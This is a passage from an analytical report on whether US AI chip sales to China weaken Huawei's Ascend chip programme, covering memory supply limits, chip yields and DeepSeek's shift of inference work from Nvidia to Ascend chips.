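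Packaging tools are perhaps the best example of imports and domestic development growing at the same time. Huawei plans to stack one processor die on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. This requires hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of two dies directly, and most of the machines for it are not covered by American export controls. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Naura launched its own hybrid bonding machine in March 2026.

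Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose LogicFolding partly because foreign tools were available. If so, foreign sales influenced which technology Huawei pursued without making the company less determined. Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend AI chip until 2030.

All this is good evidence that Chinese companies will develop substitutes for foreign products they can still buy, at least when they fear a cut-off and the government makes factories order the substitutes. It is weaker evidence about Hopper chips, because Nvidia's sales don't create customers for Huawei the way ASML's sales help create them for Naura.

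### State funding did not fall when chip sales resumed

In May 2024 China established the third phase of the Big Fund, its national chip investment fund, with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), about 70 percent more in yuan than the second phase. Chinese companies were freely buying Nvidia's H20 chips at the time, but this did not stop Beijing from making its largest commitment yet.

Washington allowed H20 sales to resume in the summer of 2025. That October the Communist Party published its proposals for the 2026–2030 Five-Year Plan, which called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in core technologies and listed chips first. The proposals set no percentage for self-sufficiency, perhaps because the earlier targets had proved embarrassing. Bloomberg reported a possible $70 billion package in December, within days of Trump approving H200 sales.

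There are no known cuts or delays in any of these programmes. This is only limited evidence against a strong urgency effect among officials, because the third fund predates both American decisions and Beijing was only considering the $70 billion package. More importantly, Beijing turned away most of the chips that Washington had approved, so imports gave officials little reason to relax.

State money also covers only part of what the industry spends. The entire third fund is slightly smaller than China's spending on chipmaking tools in 2025 alone. Local governments in particular provide other subsidies, and foreign-owned plants account for some of the spending on tools. But Chinese chipmakers still have to get much of the money for expansion from customers, lenders and private investors. A lasting loss of orders to Nvidia could therefore reduce investment even if Beijing never cut its funding.

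### What limits the output of AI chips

Supply, rather than demand, limited Huawei's AI chip sales in 2026. In September it shelved plans to sell the chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and identifies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the main limit on production.

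| Ascend model | Memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese companies can make | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

On these figures, about a third of Huawei's chips and roughly 40 percent of their combined processing power depend on foreign HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The smuggling estimates are very uncertain because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in two memory distributors' revenue.

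The total may be too high. Huawei shipped 572,000 Ascends in the first half of the year, so it would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach that total. The figure for Chinese HBM is especially doubtful. Epoch AI allows five months between the start of a memory wafer and a finished Ascend, so the HBM for 240,000 chips would have had to enter production by about July. Yet Downing reported that as late as 25 November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume.

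CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, is trying to expand quickly. SemiAnalysis estimates that its HBM capacity will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would produce only about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028 if it were restricted to Chinese HBM, not much more than the 880,000 Epoch expects from all sources in 2026. Huawei could make more by using smuggled or slower memory, but the estimate shows how much its current output depends on supplies that Chinese factories cannot yet replace.

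Processor dies are a less immediate problem. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print its finest patterns in several passes with DUV machines, which is slower and leaves more room for error. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. It expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process this decade.

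SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, also depends on how large they are. A simple model assumes that defects fall randomly across a wafer:

**Yield = e^(−D × A)**

D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI uses the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone processor with an assumed yield of 70 percent. At the same defect rate, larger dies have the following yields.

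| Die | Area (square millimetres) | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 | 70% |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 | about 35% |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 | about 18% |
| Nearly the largest possible die | 800 | 12% |

At this defect rate, a wafer would give more than three times as many working dies of the Ascend 950's size as of the 910C's, which is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950. These figures are not measurements of SMIC's actual yields. Huawei gave up some performance per chip by choosing the smaller dies, as the 950 has about half the H100's processing power, compared with about three quarters for the 910C.

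### The Horinger data centre

Power and buildings do not seem to be the main constraint. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. It estimates how much power the computers could use from the number and size of the cooling units on the roofs. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts, and three showed signs of operation, such as moving fans.

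Cottier and Bye estimate that the campus is running about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these have the processing power of about 81,000 H100s, or roughly 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The uncertainty range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. Nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips, so Cottier and Bye assume that Huawei filled each building with the models it was selling about four months before the building opened.

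Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so this campus would hold more than a tenth of them. Chips in Huawei's own data centre are less exposed to competition from Nvidia than chips it sells to ByteDance, because Huawei is unlikely to equip its flagship site with H200s. But Huawei still needs customers to use the chips in its data centre. If those customers had their own H200s, Huawei could lose computing work, and the feedback that comes with it, even if it lost no chip sales.

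### Would more orders produce more chips?

More orders for Huawei's chips would mostly have lengthened the waiting list in 2026. The version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year needs four stacks of HBM. Four more stacks could let Huawei finish another chip, but another order would not supply them. Huawei can use slower memory instead, as it does in half its chips, but the resulting chips are worse for much inference work.

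Orders have more influence on how much HBM China makes in later years. CXMT can use its capacity for HBM or for ordinary memory, which is very profitable during the present shortage. Its revenue reached 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, and Zhang reports that it has signed long-term supply agreements with several major customers to make future demand easier to predict. Huawei and other Chinese AI chip designers are the obvious buyers of its HBM. If they expected to lose sales to Nvidia, they might commit to buying less, and CXMT would have good reason to make ordinary memory instead. Beijing could press CXMT to keep making HBM, as it reportedly pressed SMIC to give Huawei priority, but CXMT would be giving up more profitable business.

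Even with money and orders, CXMT might not be able to get the machines it needs to make HBM, which consists of stacked dies connected by tiny vertical wires. According to Epoch AI, US export controls cover the tools that deposit metal for these wires and some of the tools that etch the holes, though Tokyo Electron's etching machines remain available. Tightening these controls could therefore slow CXMT more than any plausible loss of orders to Nvidia, and loosening them could speed it up even if Nvidia were selling freely.

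Very large imports might be an exception. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Imports on that scale could make CXMT and SMIC doubt that customers would need their extra output. The January 2026 rule allowed at most about a third of that number, and Beijing let in only a small fraction of those.

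This may change towards the end of the decade. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 memory will be less of a constraint and the weaker performance of each Ascend chip will be a greater one. Huawei would then have more chips to sell, but Nvidia's lead per chip would be growing. If Washington still allowed China to buy chips better than Huawei's, buyers could turn down Ascends that Huawei had already made, and foreign sales would reduce Huawei's revenue much more than they did in 2026.

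## DeepSeek: whether software ties Chinese developers to Nvidia

If Huawei has spare Ascend chips by 2028, it will need customers whose code runs well on them. Lutnick's plan to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology rested on the assumption that few of them would have code like that. DeepSeek is the best test of that assumption so far, because it publishes much of its software and because it tried and failed to train on Ascends in 2025 but was using them to serve customers by December 2026.

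### How code could tie a company to Nvidia

Developers usually write an AI model in a general programming framework that works with many chips. The framework runs the calculations using kernels, short programs that each do one job, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. A kernel has to suit a particular chip to run fast, because chips differ in how much data they can keep close to the processor and how quickly they can fetch more. Other software moves data between chips, manages memory and schedules the work. Nvidia's kernels and this other Nvidia software are part of CUDA or built on it. Huawei's equivalent of CUDA is Compute Architecture for Neural Networks, or CANN, according to the South China Morning Post.

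To move a model to Ascend, engineers first get it to run and give correct answers. They then rewrite the slow parts until the chip is fast enough to be worth using, which usually takes much longer. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) reports that developers tuned most inference software for CUDA over many years, which left Ascend's supporters to adapt it at high cost and with slow returns. Huawei's production problems may add to the work. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) found many variants of the Ascend 950 with different core counts and memory sizes, partly because only some of the parts Huawei gets meet the full specification. Code tuned for one variant may not be the best for another.

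This work takes about as much effort for a company with 1,000 Ascends as for one with 100,000. A company that can get only a few has little reason to do it, especially if it already has Nvidia chips. A shortage of Ascends therefore helps keep developers on CUDA, even if they would happily use Huawei's chips if they could get more of them.

Chipmakers also depend on their users to improve the software. This learning effect helps even Nvidia, the company that needs it least. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, Nvidia's own inference software ran it badly. Engineers at SemiAnalysis fixed part of the code, and Nvidia added the fix to its product, so all its other customers could benefit.

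DeepSeek may have helped Nvidia in a similar way. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, said on a podcast that Jensen Huang had visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers for technical advice. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), Nvidia's chips had a bottleneck in moving data, and DeepSeek suggested changes to the chip design. The story is second-hand, and 凤凰网 could only guess that the visit took place around 2024. If the story is true, selling to China gave Nvidia, rather than Huawei, design advice as well as revenue.

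### Why inference moves first

Inference is much easier to move to non-Nvidia chips than training. A finished model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, no longer change, so engineers can tune the software for one fixed set of calculations. Zhong Xinlong of the Chinese research institute CCID makes this point in 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026). If a chip fails while handling a user's request, another can take over.

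Training requires more calculation than serving users because it must work out how to change the model's weights at every step. Thousands of chips may have to exchange results for weeks. One unstable chip can stop the whole run, and slow links between chips can leave many of them idle. A company can therefore depend on Nvidia for training while it serves most of its users on Ascend chips.

### From the failed training run to live traffic

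DeepSeek trained R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025, on Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model*. Officials then encouraged it to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025), a Financial Times report based on three people familiar with the matter, describes persistent technical problems during that training. DeepSeek missed a planned May launch and went back to Nvidia for training, but kept working with Huawei on inference.

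Software was only part of the problem. SemiWiki's *Difficulties training the start-up's latest model with Huawei's Ascend chips*, summarising the Financial Times, lists unstable chips, slow links between them and weaker software. Better code can work around some hardware faults, but DeepSeek might well have failed to train the model on Ascend chips even if CUDA had never existed.

On 24 April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of V4, which it had adapted to run on Huawei chips, as Baptista reported for Reuters. Several Chinese chipmakers supported the model the same day. Until then only Nvidia had supported a new model on the day of its release, while other chips usually took months, according to TrendForce. *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), carried on a Hangzhou government website, called V4 a break with Chinese developers' near-total reliance on CUDA for training and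 inference. This was an overstatement about training, because Huawei said its chips had played some part in training V4, but how much of the work they did is unknown, according to Quartz (2026).

DeepSeek and Huawei worked much more closely after that. On 30 September DeepSeek published programming tools for Ascend, which it had developed with Huawei's help. The two companies were also working on a system of 128 Ascend 950s. DeepSeek promoted TileLang, a programming language meant to work on many kinds of chip, as simpler than CUDA. It presented TileLang as a basis for "independent, self-controlled" software, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026).

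On 1 December DeepSeek released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend, and said that Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). "Substantial" could mean a tenth of the traffic or most of it. Even so, serving paying customers is a much harder test than running a demonstration on release day.

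| Model | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (January 2025) | Nvidia | – |
| R1's planned successor (2025) | Ascend attempt failed, then Nvidia | Work on Ascend continued |
| V4 (April 2026) | Huawei chips used for some of it | Adapted to Ascend |
| V4.1 Flash (December 2026) | – | Substantial live traffic on Ascend 950 |

HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also published figures comparing the Ascend 950DT with an unnamed rival chip. 凤凰网 inferred from the hardware listed with the code that the rival was an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

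| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Rival | Ascend relative to rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading input, per chip (thousand tokens a second) | 26.0 | 77.7 | 33% |
| Writing output, per chip (thousand tokens a second) | 7.4 | 17.8 | 42% |
| Typical wait for the first token (milliseconds) | 277 | 205 | 35% longer |
| Revenue per chip per hour, at off-peak prices (yuan) | 118 | 318 | 37% |

Users would barely notice the difference in waiting time, but DeepSeek would need almost three Ascends to earn the revenue it could get from one of the rival chips. The Ascend figures come from a two-hour sample in which the system could reuse earlier results for 97 percent of the input. They fairly represent DeepSeek's own service during that period, but not how the chip would perform for a company with different users. 凤凰网 says the rival chip's figures came from public benchmarks, so the two chips may have run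 somewhat different workloads.

Other companies would also struggle to match DeepSeek's results from the published code alone. Zhong says DeepSeek has not released all the components that store earlier results and share work between machines. But other developers no longer have to start from scratch, and Huawei benefits whenever an Ascend chip uses this skilled team's work. This is why the Institute for Progress, which argued that foreign chip sales would do little harm to Huawei, treated Huawei's loss of expert users as a weak point in its argument.

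### The case that dependence will not last

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) had predicted much of this fifteen months earlier. Its paper *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) accepts that CUDA encourages companies to keep buying Nvidia chips, but argues that the effect is temporary. It compares AI chips to generators. A utility can cut off power or raise its price at any time, but the maker of a generator has no control over it after the sale, and the owner can later replace it with another brand.

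The comparison works for the hardware but leaves out the code. A lamp runs on electricity from any generator, but developers have to translate or rewrite a CUDA kernel before it runs on an Ascend chip. CNAS calls the cost of switching "significant, but surmountable".

Its best evidence comes from the United States. Anthropic first trained its Claude models on Nvidia chips but by 2025 did most of its computing on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Google DeepMind also moved from Nvidia to TPUs. Both companies could still buy from Nvidia, so they did not switch because of a shortage created by export controls. CNAS argues that if American companies could leave Nvidia without any political pressure, Chinese companies with strong national reasons to do so probably can too.

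The American examples are good evidence that a capable team can leave CUDA, even for training, but weaker evidence that Chinese teams would do so if they could buy freely from Nvidia. Google designs its own TPUs, so it gains from using them, just as Huawei gains from putting Kirin processors in its phones. Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic and wanted a leading customer for its Trainium chips. Google and Amazon could also use TSMC's factories and buy the best memory. DeepSeek, by contrast, doesn't own Huawei, whose chips are slower than Nvidia's and in short supply.

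In the full text, published by Just Security, CNAS also noted that DeepSeek was already adapting its software for inference on Chinese chips and that Huawei was trying to make CUDA work on chips from other makers. CNAS expected setbacks but thought that software able to run on either country's chips would eventually overcome Nvidia's advantage. DeepSeek's new tools fit that forecast well, but DeepSeek developed them in a year when very few licensed Nvidia chips reached mainland China. CNAS's prediction that Chinese companies would escape dependence even if the United States sold them chips therefore remains untested.

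### Training still depended on Nvidia

The best argument against CNAS is that Nvidia kept the most demanding work even as it lost most of the market. In July 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) put Chinese makers' share of the country's AI chip market above half. *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI* (Li, 2026) reported that Beijing was then preparing to let DeepSeek, among others, buy H200s. DeepSeek, the most prominent user of Ascend chips, was therefore one of the few companies that Beijing thought needed Nvidia.

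Still, a company can depend on Nvidia's chips without being tied to them by software. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that Huawei is about two years behind Nvidia, according to HardverFokusz.hu. If developers train on Nvidia because its chips are faster and more reliable, they should move once Huawei's are good enough, but if the reason is CUDA, they would hesitate even then. Chinese companies have not yet had an alternative training chip equal to Nvidia's, so no one can say how much they would hesitate.

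Huawei may soon provide better evidence. Liang told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Huawei expects its systems to be widely used for training in 2027. Shan and Patel think DeepSeek will probably rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, perhaps 2027. Huawei is promoting its own product, and DeepSeek could receive the chips without managing to complete a training run on them, but it now has far more experience with Ascend than it had in early 2025.

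The reliance matters even if it lasts only a few more years. DeepSeek's work on inference improves some of the Ascend software that training needs, including the code that moves data between chips, but it won't expose every fault that appears in training. CNAS could be right that China will eventually escape dependence, but H200 sales could still delay that.

Artificial intelligence may shorten the delay. In a leaked record of an investor meeting, published by 界面新闻 as *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026), Liang said that the protection CUDA gives Nvidia was breaking down quickly, partly because AI can now write the code a rival needs. *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees something similar. Both men have an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible. AI is well suited to rewriting kernels because a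 program can check whether the new version gives the same answers and runs faster. Unstable chips and slow links are much harder to fix this way. AI-written code would therefore make developers less dependent on CUDA, but it would not give Huawei a better training chip.

### What moved DeepSeek?

DeepSeek's failed run in 2025 suggests that the Chinese government cannot simply order its leading developers to use Huawei's Ascend chips, at least for training. If it could, American sales would make little difference to Huawei's software. Beijing could have forbidden DeepSeek's return to Nvidia, but it would have risked crippling one of its best AI companies.

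There is better evidence for a shortage of computing power. Liang said in the leaked record that DeepSeek lacks the computing power, not the will, to build larger models. Shan and Patel describe an exchange in which Huawei needs a leading AI company to prove its chips, while DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". DeepSeek could afford more chips. It had just raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), enough to buy about 270,000 H200s at the reported price of $27,000 each. That is more than Beijing was reportedly willing to let into the whole country in July.

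Beijing therefore caused much of the scarcity by holding back most of the H200s that Washington had approved. In 2025, when Nvidia chips were easier to get, Chinese officials asked DeepSeek to use Ascend, but it went back to Nvidia. In 2026 they limited the supply of Nvidia chips, and Ascend became part of DeepSeek's main business. The two cases are not fully comparable, because the Ascend 950 is a newer chip and inference is easier than training. But they suggest that Beijing influences developers more by restricting imports than by asking them to buy Chinese chips.

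DeepSeek also had commercial reasons to move to Huawei's chips. In April it said it expected to cut V4-Pro's price later in the year as Huawei made more Ascend 950s, according to Fortune (2026). Whether the Ascend is a good buy depends on the rival chip's price. With 37 percent of the rival's revenue per hour, an Ascend earns as much per dollar spent if it costs 37 percent as much. If the rival is a Blackwell at about $46,000, the average price the Institute for Progress used, DeepSeek should pay no more than about $17,000 for an Ascend. In October a Blackwell server cost more than 20 million yuan on China's unofficial market. If it held eight chips, the limit at that price was about $135,000 per Ascend, including its share of the server.

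These calculations ignore electricity and the cost of adapting software, but they show how much DeepSeek's own interest depends on export controls and import limits. Huawei's Ascend chips could be better value than smuggled Blackwells even if they are worse value than legally imported ones. Cheaper Nvidia chips would weaken the commercial case for Huawei even if DeepSeek's managers cared only about profit and Beijing gave them no instructions.

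Engineers' time is limited too. Liang says DeepSeek chooses to leave many things undone so that its staff can concentrate. Tuning Ascend kernels is worth their time when it is the best way to get more computing power. If DeepSeek could buy 270,000 H200s, it would probably move some of those engineers to its next model. Fear of another cut-off would give it a reason to keep an Ascend team, but perhaps a smaller one.

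The effect of sales on Huawei's software would therefore depend on what DeepSeek and similar companies did with the chips. Zhong expects that moving inference to Chinese chips will free the best hardware for research on new models. That arrangement is close to what Beijing asked for in July. A limited number of H200s could then go to training while DeepSeek kept improving Ascend for inference, so Huawei would lose help mainly with training. Unlimited sales could draw the inference work back to Nvidia as well.

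DeepSeek has kept open the option of returning to Nvidia. Its inference software supports both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026), and the Nvidia version is for Blackwell, which American rules keep out of China. CNAS saw software that runs on either country's chips as a way for Chinese companies to leave Nvidia, but such software also makes it easier for them to return. If good Nvidia chips went on open sale in China, DeepSeek could move much of its traffic back to them without a long rewrite of its code. Huawei would then get less attention from DeepSeek, its best user, though it would keep the code that DeepSeek has already published.
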